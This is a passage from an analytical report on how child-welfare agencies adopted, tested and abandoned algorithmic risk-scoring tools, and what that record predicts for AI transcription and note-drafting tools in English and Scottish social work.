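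Tolley wrote "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats" on the briefing and ordered the work to stop. Bukowitz and O’Loughlin (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, interviewed Tolley and concluded that she had taken the plan to mean withholding services from children at risk, which the ministry had not intended. Part of her objection still holds, because officials would have held a list of the babies they thought most likely to come to harm and, except in extreme cases, would have done nothing about it. But they did not yet know how reliable the list was, which the study was meant to find out. On the earlier figures, more than two thirds of the children on it would have had no confirmed maltreatment by age five.

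The ministry had made the plan harder to defend. McLean reports in *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study* that officials asked an ethics committee to consider the application in secret. The two reviewers they had commissioned disagreed. Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician, wanted the whole study stopped, arguing that slightly better predictions would do nothing about the poverty behind much abuse. Aron Shlonsky, a professor of evidence-informed practice, found the plan "very compelling". Tolley also doubted that the public would accept officials knocking on doors because of a score. Brendan Boyle, who ran the ministry, later said it should have improved the minister's understanding before asking for support, and won over social workers too.

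The New Zealand project therefore ended for political reasons before the live test began. A much smaller exercise remained, in which intake workers would decide on past cases, some with the score and some without. The ministry planned to use eight cases for the test itself, which is too few to show how a score affects rare but serious mistakes. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin mention no results and treat Tolley's decision as the end of the tool in New Zealand.

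### Illinois and Rapid Safety Feedback

Illinois went ahead with far less evidence. George Sheldon took over the state's Department of Children and Family Services in 2015, after a series of child deaths, and the Chicago Tribune describes Rapid Safety Feedback as central to the reforms he promised. The tool scored children from 1 to 100 for their risk of death or serious injury within two years. The supplier intended experienced reviewers to then check the high-scoring cases and coach the investigators.

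The supplier, a Florida non-profit called Eckerd, had developed the method in Hillsborough County after studying a spike in child deaths there, according to The Chronicle of Social Change. The method's record in that county was the main argument for buying it. Results after a spike are weak evidence, because an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one regardless of what anyone does. Eckerd also publicised praise from a national commission on child deaths, which had called the approach "innovative" and suggested that other states look to it. By then Eckerd was adapting the tool for five states, including Illinois.

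*DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) quotes the Tribune's account of the program. The software gave more than 4,100 children a 90% or greater probability of death or injury, and 369 of them a probability of 100%. Taken literally, these probabilities implied at least 3,690 deaths or serious injuries in two years. Caseworkers could not keep up with the alerts. Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old girl whose family the agency had investigated at least ten times, had not received a high score before she died in April 2017.

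Sheldon left that June, after the Tribune reported on contracts he gave to former associates. According to a Tribune passage that a reader posted under Miller's article, two state inspectors found in July that the agency had mismanaged the deal by classing it as a grant, which avoided competitive bidding. Beverly Walker, who succeeded Sheldon, ended the $366,000 programme in December. Associated Press (2017) quotes her as saying that the programme "didn't seem to be predicting much".

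Eckerd Connects, as the supplier was by then called, replied that the agency had supplied faulty data and that the scores measured how closely a child resembled past victims, not the chance of death. It said that the wording on the agency's screens was confusing, that it had corrected this as soon as it knew, and that 4,100 was less than 3% of the cases analysed. Its explanation of the scores is fair, but a trial with a few caseworkers would probably have kept the misleading wording from reaching the rest. As for the data, the agency was itself looking for better ways to link its investigations when it dropped the tool.

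Walker's reason was weaker than it sounds. A tool that flags 3% of children will miss many deaths even if it works. If it could catch 30% of them, it would still miss all of five deaths about one time in six. To judge the tool, the agency would have needed to count all the deaths and serious injuries over the two years and compare the rates among flagged and unflagged children. Nobody seems to have published that count. The decision may still have been right, because *Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process* (2022) found no reduction in severe repeat maltreatment (odds ratio 1.05, where 1 means no difference). It studied one statewide programme over several years and compared high-risk children whose cases received the extra review with similar children who had the usual service.

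### Los Angeles, Oregon and Denmark

Los Angeles County began developing a model at about the time New Zealand was stopping its own. The software company SAS ran the model on past cases, and it produced many false alarms. The county never used it in live casework. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to a tool being dropped because of a test. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, count Los Angeles and Illinois among the agencies that shut down their programmes, and add that Oregon did so in June 2022. Los Angeles later adopted other models.

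Oregon had used a hotline tool inspired by Allegheny County's since 2018. A few weeks after the Associated Press published its spring 2022 article on race and the Allegheny tool, Oregon announced that it would replace its own tool with a Structured Decision Making checklist. The timing suggests that press coverage influenced Oregon's decision, although the article was mainly about Allegheny's tool. Allegheny County published a rebuttal and kept using its tool.

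Denmark had two separate projects. In the Gladsaxe model, a municipality near Copenhagen wanted to combine records to identify vulnerable children early. Redden and colleagues list it as a system that Denmark decided not to pursue in 2018. The other, Decision Support, scored reports of concern about children to help caseworkers judge them. Nobody had formally evaluated it. Moreau, Sinatra and Sekara used freedom of information law to obtain part of the system and published an independent audit, *Failing Our Youngest*, in 2024. They found inconsistent scores, age discrimination, a poor proxy for maltreatment, and information leakage, which means that a model has access in training to data it should not have, so its accuracy looks better than it is. They advised local authorities against using such tools.

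### The cases side by side

In the table, "outside validation" means that someone other than the developers tested the scores, or that the developers tested them against records from outside the agency. A "stop rule" is a condition, set in advance, for halting the project. A dash means that the accounts named here don't settle the point.

| Agency | Outside validation | Impact evaluation | Stop rule | Published documentation | Outcome |
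|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | Hospital records; outside audit in 2023 | Two, the first published after the county had replaced the model | None published | Detailed for versions 1 and 2 | Still in use in 2026 |
| Bristol | None; reviewers could not find the code | None | An alert to prompt a rebuild | A residents' guide, now out of date | Closed in 2023 after staff complaints |
| New Zealand | Outside review of the study on past records | None; never in live use | Approval needed between phases; a safety board | Feasibility study, ethical reviews, privacy assessment | Stopped by the minister in 2014 |
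| Illinois | None at launch | None | – | Supplier's account | Ended in 2017 after deaths, press reports and a change of director |
| Los Angeles County, first model | – | None; never in live use | – | – | Dropped after a test on past cases |
| Oregon | – | – | – | – | Dropped in 2022 after press reports about Allegheny |
| Denmark, Gladsaxe | – | None; not pursued | – | – | Dropped in 2018 |
| Denmark, Decision Support | Audit in 2024, after the system was built | None before the audit | – | Partial, through freedom of information | Auditors advised against use |

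New Zealand had the most evidence before launch but never put its tool into use, while Illinois had some of the least and launched statewide. The strength of the evidence therefore did not determine which tools reached workers, nor did it clearly determine which ones lasted. Only Allegheny paid for impact evaluations and only Allegheny still uses its tool, but the county had used it for more than two years before the first evaluation came out. A county that commits to evaluation may also have money, stable management and good data, any of which could keep a tool in use.

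### Six explanations for drift

Budget pressure and scandal better explain why agencies start using risk models than why their evidence falls behind. Cuts came before Bristol's project, and child deaths helped bring in the tool in Illinois. In England, the government also encouraged councils. Supporting Families (2018), the official blog of the Troubled Families programme, praised pilot areas for pioneering predictive analytics and suggested that councils could use it to identify whom to help. But New Zealand's government also believed that it was wasting money and failing children, and its project never went live. Scandal can also contribute to a tool's end, as another death did in Illinois.

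Money explains some of the gap in testing. Allegheny's two outside evaluations cost roughly $390,000, slightly more than the whole Illinois programme. An agency that buys a model to save money will find it hard to spend the same amount again on finding out whether it works.

Describing a model as "decision support only" cannot explain the differences between agencies, because nearly all of them did so. New Zealand's ministry wrote that a model should inform professional judgement and not replace it, and its officials still commissioned several reviews. The description may lower the standard of proof everywhere. If a worker always makes the final decision, a bad outcome can look like the worker's mistake, and nobody has to show that the score helps. Eckerd used similar reasoning in its reply to the Tribune, stressing that trained professionals should review each case. Human review would be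 a stronger safeguard if workers always set aside misleading scores, but workers in Allegheny did not always do so when the software showed a high-risk label by mistake.

The explanation that evaluation is slower than model change fits Allegheny very well, since the county replaced version 1 before the report on it appeared. It fits the other cases poorly. Bristol's model lost most of its inputs, but the council had never started an impact evaluation. Illinois kept the same program for about two years, long enough to compare death and injury rates, but no one had planned to.

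Supplier secrecy is a more plausible reason for stopping in Illinois and Hackney, where private firms supplied the software. Munro (2019), in *Predictive analytics in child protection*, notes that many companies refuse to publish their algorithms, which makes judgements hard to challenge. But Bristol built its own tool and still could not produce the code, while Allegheny hired outside developers who published their methods. Who owns the software seems to matter less than whether the contract requires the builder to publish and hand over the work. An agency can include that requirement in any contract, but adding it later is much harder.

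Bristol's project suffered most from losing the staff who built the tool, because they had documented so little. In New Zealand and Illinois, new leaders ended the tools. Tolley, in New Zealand, had just replaced a minister who favoured the model, and Walker, in Illinois, had replaced the director who bought the tool. Neither had promised that it would work, so neither lost face by stopping it. This explanation best fits the two endings, but it rests on only two cases, and new leaders who keep a tool are seldom reported.

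As far as the published accounts show, no rule in any of these places requires agencies to test their models, so testing depended heavily on who was in charge. Allegheny's managers wanted evaluations and paid for them, while Bristol's cited a lack of resources. Rules can also make a model harder to test than to use. New Zealand's officials applied to an ethics committee for permission to run a study that would have changed nothing for most families, whereas Illinois used a grant to give its caseworkers risk scores.

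The last explanation, that no rule requires agencies to test their tools, is the most general, but how much it matters in a given agency depends on money and staffing. An agency with a budget, a stable team and a curious manager will test its tool anyway. Most agencies lack at least one of these, and nothing forces them to test.

### The case for learning by use

Some people think stopping was the real mistake. *Overhaul of Child, Youth and Family needs to be evidence-driven*, from the think tank the New Zealand Initiative, criticised Tolley for rejecting a study that could have helped the government direct its services. Crampton and Dare (2023) are more critical, in articles that a New Zealand blog reprinted together. Eric Crampton, the think tank's chief economist, argues that an American county can try something and let others copy it, but one bad ministerial decision in a centralised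 country can do harm for a very long time. Dare, who had reviewed the ethics of the model, calls Tolley's "lab rats" remark inflammatory.

The results since then support this argument. Because Allegheny County used its tool, researchers were able to carry out two impact evaluations and the study that found a narrower racial gap, and to discover that screeners often recognized when scores were wrong. New Zealand learned almost nothing about how a score would work in practice.

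Supporters add that nobody validated unaided judgement before relying on it. Munro cites several studies in which professionals disagreed about what counts as maltreatment and which cases to investigate. Errors in judgement also tend to stay hidden, because nobody learns what would have happened to a child if a court had not removed them from home. The New Zealand feasibility study concluded that risk tools based on research are more accurate than professional judgement. Banning every imperfect model would therefore leave children with a method that also leads to many mistakes, which nobody counts.

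This comparison has two weaknesses. Most of the evidence for risk tools concerns short checklists that a worker fills in, and it may not apply to a program that reads linked databases. And if social workers' findings are unreliable, so is a model trained to predict them. Unreliable judgement is a good reason to want a better method, but it doesn't show that this method is better. In Allegheny's past records, the model sorted referrals somewhat better than staff did, though removals were the measure.

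The argument for early use also depends on the tool being evaluated. Illinois and Bristol learned little from using their tools because nobody had arranged to compare cases with and without the score. Learning from use requires a comparison like Colorado's, where a randomised trial was in place before the county gave the tool to everyone.

Agencies can sometimes learn about a model before using it in live decisions. Tolley stopped a silent test, in which the program would have scored real children while workers carried on as before. Such a test can show whether the data arrive on time and whether the predictions hold for children the model has never seen, though not whether the scores improve decisions. In Allegheny, it might have revealed the database queries that returned zeros before any screener saw a wrong score. A cautious agency would run a silent test, then a randomised trial, and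 only then put the model into general use.

### The Department for Education's guidance

England's Department for Education recommended something close to this order in April 2024, in non-statutory guidance that councils may ignore. The department warns that recent evaluations of machine learning have not shown that it can identify risks to individual children, but it allows councils with good data and experienced staff to try using it.

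Under the UK government guidance, a council should set criteria for success in advance, including minimum levels of precision and sensitivity, and of accuracy for different demographic groups. It should also record decisions and children's outcomes beforehand, so that it can compare them with later ones.

The test on past data should check security as well as accuracy. In the live pilot, the council runs the tool alongside normal work without yet affecting the public. The New Zealand study would largely have fit this description. A council that buys a finished product should test it again on its own cases. It should go further only if the results are good and experts outside the project team have validated the tool. If the tool identifies individual children, the council should bring in an independent evaluator.

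After launch, named staff should review the tool at set intervals, perhaps monthly at first. They should retest its accuracy and check the quality of incoming data and whether anyone is using the tool. If the council extends the tool to new areas, data or partners, it should repeat the ethical checks and update what it tells the public. The advice on retiring a tool takes up less than a page. A council may need to wind down a tool that no longer meets its aims, preferably in stages so that other systems do not break.

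The guidance is only for English councils, but its recommendations can be set against the failures in other places too.

| Failure | Relevant advice | Would a binding version have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois displayed scores as chances of death or injury | Test the tool with its users and train them in its limits | Probably, before launch |
| Illinois supplied faulty data | Audit the data; test bought tools locally | Probably, before launch |
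| Allegheny's live queries returned zeros | Run the tool on live data in parallel; check inputs regularly | Probably, within months |
| Police dropped Bristol's council data | Retest accuracy; repeat the checks when data or partners change | Only if it also bound the police |
| Bristol lost its code | Use version control; let outside experts inspect the code | Yes |
| Bristol's public guide went out of date | Review public information regularly | Yes |
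| Allegheny launched version 2 without an impact evaluation | Retrain and update the tool as part of routine review | Probably not |
| Bristol kept no record of why it closed the scores | None at retirement | No |

The two failures at the bottom show that the guidance is thinnest on retraining and retirement. It treats retraining mostly as maintenance, so a council could replace an independently evaluated model with one that nobody outside had tested. When a council retires a model, the guidance does not ask it to record its reasons, keep the code, or review the cases of children whom the scores had wrongly flagged or missed. It would not help a family find out whether a retired tool had affected a past decision.

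Even if the guidance were binding, each council would set its own pass mark, because the document contains no figures. What Works for Children's Social Care set its mark before testing and then reported that all its models had failed. A council that has paid for a tool has a strong reason to choose a lower mark. The guidance recommends a scrutiny group appointed by the council, but it names no outside body to check the results or order a council to stop using a tool. A binding rule would need such a body and a requirement to publish the pass mark before the test.

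## What the record predicts for language-model tools in social work

The Department for Education wrote its 2024 guidance for tools that analyse data about families. Since then, most English councils have begun using software built on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that can turn a recording or a request into a fluent document. In children's social care, a common product is the transcription tool, which records a social worker's conversation with a family and drafts the note. These tools do not produce risk scores, so the history of the older risk models is a much better guide to how agencies buy, test and abandon software than to how well this software works.

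### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

The best figures for England are in *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (July 2026), from the Local Government Association, which represents councils. The association ran the survey with the Department for Education in November and December 2025. Of the 151 authorities it invited, 110 (73%) replied, and 79% of those said their children's services were using AI. Among the authorities using AI, 95% used Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant that comes with office software many councils already have, and 53% used Magic Notes, a social work transcription tool that councils buy separately from the company Beam.

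Each council counts equally in these percentages, whether three people there have tried Copilot or every social worker records every visit. Councils that did not reply were about twice as likely as those that did to have a "requires improvement" rating from Ofsted, the inspectorate, so the survey may overstate how well councils manage the tools.

Even by that account, only 4% had an AI strategy written for children's services. Another 38% had one for the whole council, and 46% were still working on one. The association concludes that governance has not kept pace with use. That is a little harsh, since 74% had guidance for staff, which probably affects a social worker's day more than a strategy does. It is more worrying that few councils could evaluate a tool themselves. Only a third had data staff who used statistical analysis in their daily work, and about half of those councils said the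 staff were partly trained in it or not trained at all.

An earlier survey, the Local Government Association's *State of the Sector* (2025), is much weaker evidence. Of 317 councils, 104 (33%) replied, and the association warned readers not to treat the replies as representative. More than a third came from district councils, which do not run children's social care, and about 30 of the 104 sets of answers were carried over unchanged from an earlier round. The survey does give a rough idea of how adoption of the two kinds of tool compares. Among the 99 councils using or exploring AI, 83% had adopted generative AI, which produces text or images, and 20% had adopted predictive AI, the category that would include a risk score.

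In March 2026 the Department for Education opened a call for evidence, *AI & technology in children's social care* (2026), which closed on 1 May. The department admitted it had "limited information" on how councils used the tools in practice. It listed directors, managers, social workers and councils as the intended audience, but not parents or children.

The department also hired Social Finance, the non-profit that had reviewed Bristol's scores, to bring practitioners together. According to Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026), hundreds of social workers, managers and data leads met between June and October. They discussed transcription and "task-specific AI agents", which carry out a job instead of only drafting text. They agreed strongly that professional judgement must stay central, and called having a "human in the loop" (a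 person who reviews the software's output) a red line. Social Finance then drew up a training framework of five sessions. People who join such a group are probably more careful than the average user, so their agreement is better evidence of what the profession wants than of how social workers use these tools when they are busy.

On 20 November 2026 the government published the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, guidance for both children's and adults' services. Like the 2024 document, it is non-statutory. It appeared about a year after four in five councils said in the survey that they were already using AI.

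In the United States, an executive order that President Trump signed in November 2025 directed the federal health department to expand states' use of predictive analytics and AI in foster care, including for recruiting carers and matching them with children. State and local agencies are also trying language models. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2026) describes a report by David Schwartz, based on a national roundtable of child welfare leaders, researchers and practitioners. Schwartz wants AI to answer workers' questions about policy, summarise long case histories and help with documentation, and several states have begun doing some of this. He rules out automated decisions about child safety and recommends starting with low-risk uses. Summarising case histories is probably not low-risk, because a worker who reads only the summary will decide based only on what the software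 kept.

### Invented text and who checks it

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies the effects of AI on society, published the main study of transcription tools in social work in February 2026. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers in England and Scotland who had used the tools in work with adults or children. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026), by an associate director at the institute, reports that the study covered 17 local authorities and that 85 authorities used the same transcription tool in 2025.

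The social workers interviewed were overwhelmingly enthusiastic. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the interviews in a webinar transcribed in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* from CELCIS, which works to improve children's care in Scotland. Some social workers said the tools had halved the time they spent producing documents, and some were working normal hours for the first time in years. Others saved two or three minutes here and there. Several felt more present with families because they no longer had to type or take notes.

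They also described errors. In one case the software wrote that a person had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, although nobody had mentioned them in the conversation. The social worker noticed and removed the passage before it reached the council's system. Other records contained the wrong names, or included details about the weather and a family's pets when the point of the conversation was that the parents' arguments were distressing the child. One social worker called the tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a long time correcting it.

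Each of these examples comes from somebody who caught the error, so interviews cannot show how many errors got through. Nobody Bruff's team interviewed believed their own records contained AI errors, but some were concerned about errors in their colleagues' records. At least some of these people must be wrong about themselves or their colleagues, which suggests that some errors did get through.

Individual workers are responsible for checking the tools' drafts. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, a summary of the study for probation staff, quotes its finding that social workers "assume full responsibility" for the tools while differing widely on how reliable the tools are. In CELCIS's transcript, some workers spend two minutes skimming for glaring mistakes, while others check the draft line by line and save no time. Some councils ban the tools in statutory work, and some police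 forces ban them in meetings with social workers and children.

LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) describes a study in which Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental problems compared with men's when it generated and summarised case notes. Each summary might look reasonable on its own, so even a careful reader would notice the bias only by comparing many of them.

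Nobody has published an error rate for social work notes, but researchers have measured one for medical notes. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, some recorded with actors and some scripted, through three commercial products and obtained 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and other AI reviewers then tried to refute each one. After this check, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one error. Notes from two of the products described physical examinations during telephone calls, when none could have happened. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12.

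The share of sampled notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict the reviewers' standard was. A home visit with three children talking at once could also be harder to record than a consultation. The study is good evidence that errors are common in such notes, but weak evidence for any particular rate in social work.

Medicine has not solved the regulatory problem either. Bruff told the webinar that health regulators treat the tools as clinical devices, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that none of the 27 tools in use has clinical device status.

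### The Ministry of Justice returns to prediction

While councils were adopting tools that write text, the Ministry of Justice was considering a tool closer to the older risk models. It wants to know whether machine learning could help services find children who need support before they are drawn into crime. In March 2026 it published terms of reference for an advisory panel (*Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice Advisory Panel*, 2026), which reviews proposals for accuracy, fairness, legality and practical use.

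The panel has little independence. Jake Richards, a justice minister, chairs it, and its other core members are two ministry officials and the head of the Youth Justice Board. Mark Mon-Williams, a psychologist at the University of Leeds, was the first outside adviser, and the ministry was looking for more. Advisers are unpaid and may have to sign confidentiality agreements. The panel's role is advisory, with no power to stop a project.

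The panel first met in late June. The Ministry of Justice's blog post *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice* (2026) reports that members raised several problems familiar from the older tools. They warned that describing children in terms of risk can itself contribute to criminalising them, and that services may not have the capacity to act on what a model finds. One member pointed out that children change quickly between 11 and 15, so earlier trends may not continue. The ministry promised to consider how the advice affected its "ongoing research", so some of the work had started before the panel gave any advice.

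A model that learns from police contacts will produce the same list whether people talk about a child's needs or risks, though talking about needs, as the panel prefers, may be kinder.

The blog post opens with the statistic that 80% of prolific adult offenders received their first caution or conviction as children. This figure measures sensitivity, but a service choosing whom to help needs to know precision, the share of cautioned or convicted children who become prolific offenders. Suppose that 20,000 children in one age group receive a caution or conviction, and that 1,000 people from the same age group become prolific adult offenders, including 800 of those children. The 80% figure holds, but only 4% of these children become prolific offenders. A model might narrow the list, but it would have to narrow it a great deal.

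No published source suggests that the ministry has chosen a model, and its panel met before any announced launch. The older models' accuracy problems apply almost unchanged to this plan, but for tools that write text, the comparison with those models has to be based on how organisations behave.

### Studies will describe versions no longer in use

Allegheny County said its first impact evaluation took 18 months of work. By the time the evaluation became public, the county had replaced the model it assessed, which had been in use for a little over two years. Language models change much faster, so evaluations of tools built on them may also be out of date when they are released.

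An 18-month study that began when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 would end in February 2027. At least four newer versions appeared in the first year of that period. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, and by August 2026 Fox and colleagues were using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to review medical notes. An evaluator might also not know which version a council was using. None of the three products that Fox and colleagues tested gave a version number, so the researchers could record only the dates when they collected the notes.

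The Department for Education's *Evidence-informed policymaking and fast-changing technology*, published in September 2026, proposes principles for using evidence when the technology keeps changing. A result from an older model will often be too pessimistic, because new models usually make fewer mistakes. It could also be too optimistic about a particular task. For example, a newer model that writes more smoothly may fill a gap in a recording with a sentence that is harder to doubt.

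The prediction is wrong if, at the end of 2028, most published evaluations of drafting tools in children's services name the version tested and the councils were still using that version at publication. The prediction would matter much less if researchers showed that results carry over from one version to the next, for example by running each new release on the same recordings.

### Calling a tool an assistant will lower the standard of proof

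If calling risk models "decision support" made it easier to launch them without proof that they helped, calling language-model tools "assistants" could make it even easier, because software that does the typing may not seem to need a trial.

The official case for the tools is that they reduce workload. The Department for Education asked a working group to look for ways to cut unnecessary work, and one of the group's reports, NWAG's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording*, covers these tools. The Department of Health and Social Care's press release for the November 2026 guidance is titled *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). Tools bought to save time will tend to be judged on how much time they save. Bruff's team found that councils' evaluations focused on efficiency savings, with much less on the quality of records or what happened to the people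 in them. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, the institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

Each step towards routine use can look reasonable, as in Dumfries and Galloway, a council in rural Scotland. Stephen Morgan, who runs its social work services, told the CELCIS webinar that children's social workers there were working nine unpaid hours a week and that the council could not afford more administrative staff. The council piloted Magic Notes in an adult protection team that had many vacancies. Staff reported savings of up to nine hours a week, so the council extended the tool to all of social work. It planned to repeat its study of how staff spend their time once the tool had been in full use for 12 months, which means the fuller measurement comes after the rollout.

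Morgan compares the tool to a Dictaphone and a typist, and says the council does not ask it to analyse anything. But he also describes it recording an hour of supervision between two social workers and producing a list of agreed actions, which requires judging which remarks counted as decisions. Parker also found that some social workers used the tools only for transcription and others used them for summaries.

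A plain transcription tool should not need a two-year trial, because a worker can correct a wrong sentence in a minute, whereas a needless investigation may upset a family for months. The prediction is that councils will not require tools that go beyond transcription, such as those that draft or summarise, to meet the tests that the 2024 guidance recommends for analytics, such as independent evaluation. Comparing a council's purchasing files for a risk model and a summarising tool would show whether it had asked for the same proof.

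### Generated text will enter files and lose its source

Nobody has traced a risk score from file to file, but AI-generated text has already reached the courts. In an April lecture published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026), a judge said that documents in the family courts "frequently contain AI-generated content", partly because social workers use transcription tools.

The usual routine unintentionally hides where a note came from. In Dumfries and Galloway the social worker edits the draft, copies it into the case management system and takes ownership of it. This is professionally right, but the next reader sees a social worker's note and assumes that the social worker heard everything in it. Morgan also wants managers to check that records are personal to the child and "don't look as though they've been developed by artificial Intelligence". He means this as a quality standard,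 but notes that meet it will also be harder to trace to the tool.

Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE that some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. If a council in care proceedings then relies on a record that a parent mentioned suicidal thoughts, and the parent denies it, the court has no recording to check it against. Lefley adds that deletion could also help a dishonest parent dismiss an accurate record as an AI mistake.

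A parent is often the person best placed to spot an invented sentence in a child's record, but few parents can easily check the record. In the Local Government Association's 2025 survey, 5% of councils had technology that let parents or carers view a child's records, and 4% had technology that let children view their own.

An auditor could test this prediction by following 100 AI-drafted notes into later assessments and court statements. The prediction is wrong if readers of those documents can usually tell which passages the software drafted and can still reach the recording or an approved transcript. A fair audit would also follow 100 handwritten notes, because social workers have always summarised conversations from memory, with no recording to check.

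### Checking will thin out as volume grows

The older record supports this prediction least clearly. Allegheny's screeners kept reading families' files, which was already their job, while a Bristol worker gave up checking a list of names because it took too long. The case of a social worker correcting drafts probably falls somewhere between these two.

Time pressure will depend on what councils do with the hours they save. Morgan said that Dumfries and Galloway would not use them to raise caseloads, but that some other areas had. One team leader told the Ada Lovelace researchers that targets or larger caseloads might follow, and Parker argues that councils should protect some of the saved time for checking. Eichler (2026) reports in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* that an AI tool could help to replace the posts that Worcestershire is cutting. It is unclear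 whether these posts are in children's services, but a council that uses the saved time to cut staff cannot also use it for checking.

If workers checked notes slightly less carefully, many more errors would reach the files. Dumfries and Galloway has about 300 regular users. If each produced five notes a week and the medical error rate applied, about 470 of the 1,500 drafts would contain an error. If workers corrected nine in ten of these, 47 faulty notes a week would reach the files. If they corrected seven in ten, 141 would. Social work's error rate may be quite different, but the same drop in corrections would still triple the number of faulty notes.

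Families' support for these tools seems to depend on a social worker checking the output. Jed Meers of the University of York told the webinar about an experiment in which English carers read one of three versions of an imaginary needs assessment. When a social worker checked the AI summary, carers rated the assessment about as well as one with handwritten notes, and better on some points. When the description mentioned no check, ratings were much lower on almost every measure. Parents under investigation may be less trusting than carers imagining an assessment.

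The products could record how long each draft stayed open and how much the worker changed. Practice transcripts with known mistakes could measure the share of errors that workers catch. If that share and the checking time per note both stay level over 18 months while the number of notes rises, the prediction that checking will decline is wrong. Checking time alone would not be enough to test the prediction, because a better draft needs fewer corrections.

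### Withdrawal will leave few records

Bristol's exploitation scores were a named project with a team, yet they closed without a recorded reason. Use of a general assistant may not even have a closing date, because it can end when a council changes a licence or a setting in Copilot, or when staff gradually go back to typing. Parker also describes "shadow use", in which workers use a general tool that nobody bought for the purpose. Councils are unlikely to record when such use ends, since they never recorded when it began.

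Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 staff to use the tool, and about 300 use it regularly. Morgan, who chose not to make it compulsory, attributes some of the difference to doubts and a lack of confidence. The 800 or so others may include people who tried it, found errors and stopped. Their reasons, which a list of licences won't include, would be useful to any council considering buying the same tool.

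A sudden withdrawal would leave even less of a record. Parker warns that one high-profile error could cause councils across the sector to abandon the technology at once. Officials would then want to remove the tool quickly, and few would list the children whose files contained its drafts.

It would help if councils followed the study's recommendation to enter the tools in the government's public register of algorithms. An entry would show that a tool had existed, though not necessarily why the council stopped using it. The prediction would be wrong if most of the next ten councils to drop a transcription tool published the date, the product, the reason, and what they did about notes already on file.

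### Where the comparison fails

Each claim in a note is right or wrong on its own, whereas a risk score can be judged only across many children. A mother who reads that she threatened her son can say that she did not, but no family can show that its score of 17 should have been a 12. Notes also have no cut-off that sets a default decision, so the evidence on how workers respond to high-risk labels does not transfer to them. The drawback is that no single figure summarises the quality of notes as the AUC does for risk scores, and the wide range that Fox and colleagues found shows how much a supplier could gain by choosing a lenient reviewer.

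Newer models are also far more accurate at many tasks. Case notes did not reliably improve the What Works models of 2020, but the language models of 2026 read such documents much better. A second model with access to the recording could also check a draft and flag every statement that nobody made, which might keep errors out of the files even if people read less carefully. Models are weaker at noticing what a note leaves out, as Fox and colleagues argue in a companion paper, but tired social workers also miss omissions.

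Even a language model that interprets every word in a case file correctly still has to predict a rare event from records of what an agency chose to do. Better language processing does not improve the outcome data, so it will help transcription much more than it helps the Ministry of Justice predict risk.

Errors in a note can sometimes be found by checking the recording, which is probably the greatest advantage of these tools over the older ones. Allegheny's developers could never see what would have happened to a family that nobody investigated. But the check is possible only while the audio is kept. Care proceedings may begin long after the first visit, so a 30-day limit on keeping recordings can run out before anybody knows that a particular note matters. Police and prosecutors have already agreed that it is important to keep the original audio when they use AI transcription, according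 to Hilborne. Family services would have a harder choice, since a permanent archive of children talking about their parents is a serious risk in itself. JUSTICE recommends that judges, social workers and families help to set the rules.

Trials can also be quicker. A study of removals may wait up to two years for its outcome, while a note is ready within minutes of the conversation. Fox and colleagues collected most of their notes between 9 and 11 August 2026 and began reviewing them on the 12th. A council could randomly assign the weeks in which each team uses the tool, then compare the notes with the recordings before the supplier releases another version. Routine trials of this kind would refute the prediction about outdated studies. They would not show whether children are safer or whether courts make better decisions. Learning that would take as long as it did for the risk scores.

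The last difference, that many social workers like the new tools, is a disadvantage. Parker writes that in the institute's earlier research, data-driven tools had conflicted with social workers' professional judgment, whereas many welcomed transcription as an improvement to their practice. Bristol stopped using its risk scores after staff complained. Software that reduces social workers' evening work will have fewer critics inside the council, so someone else may have to look for its mistakes.
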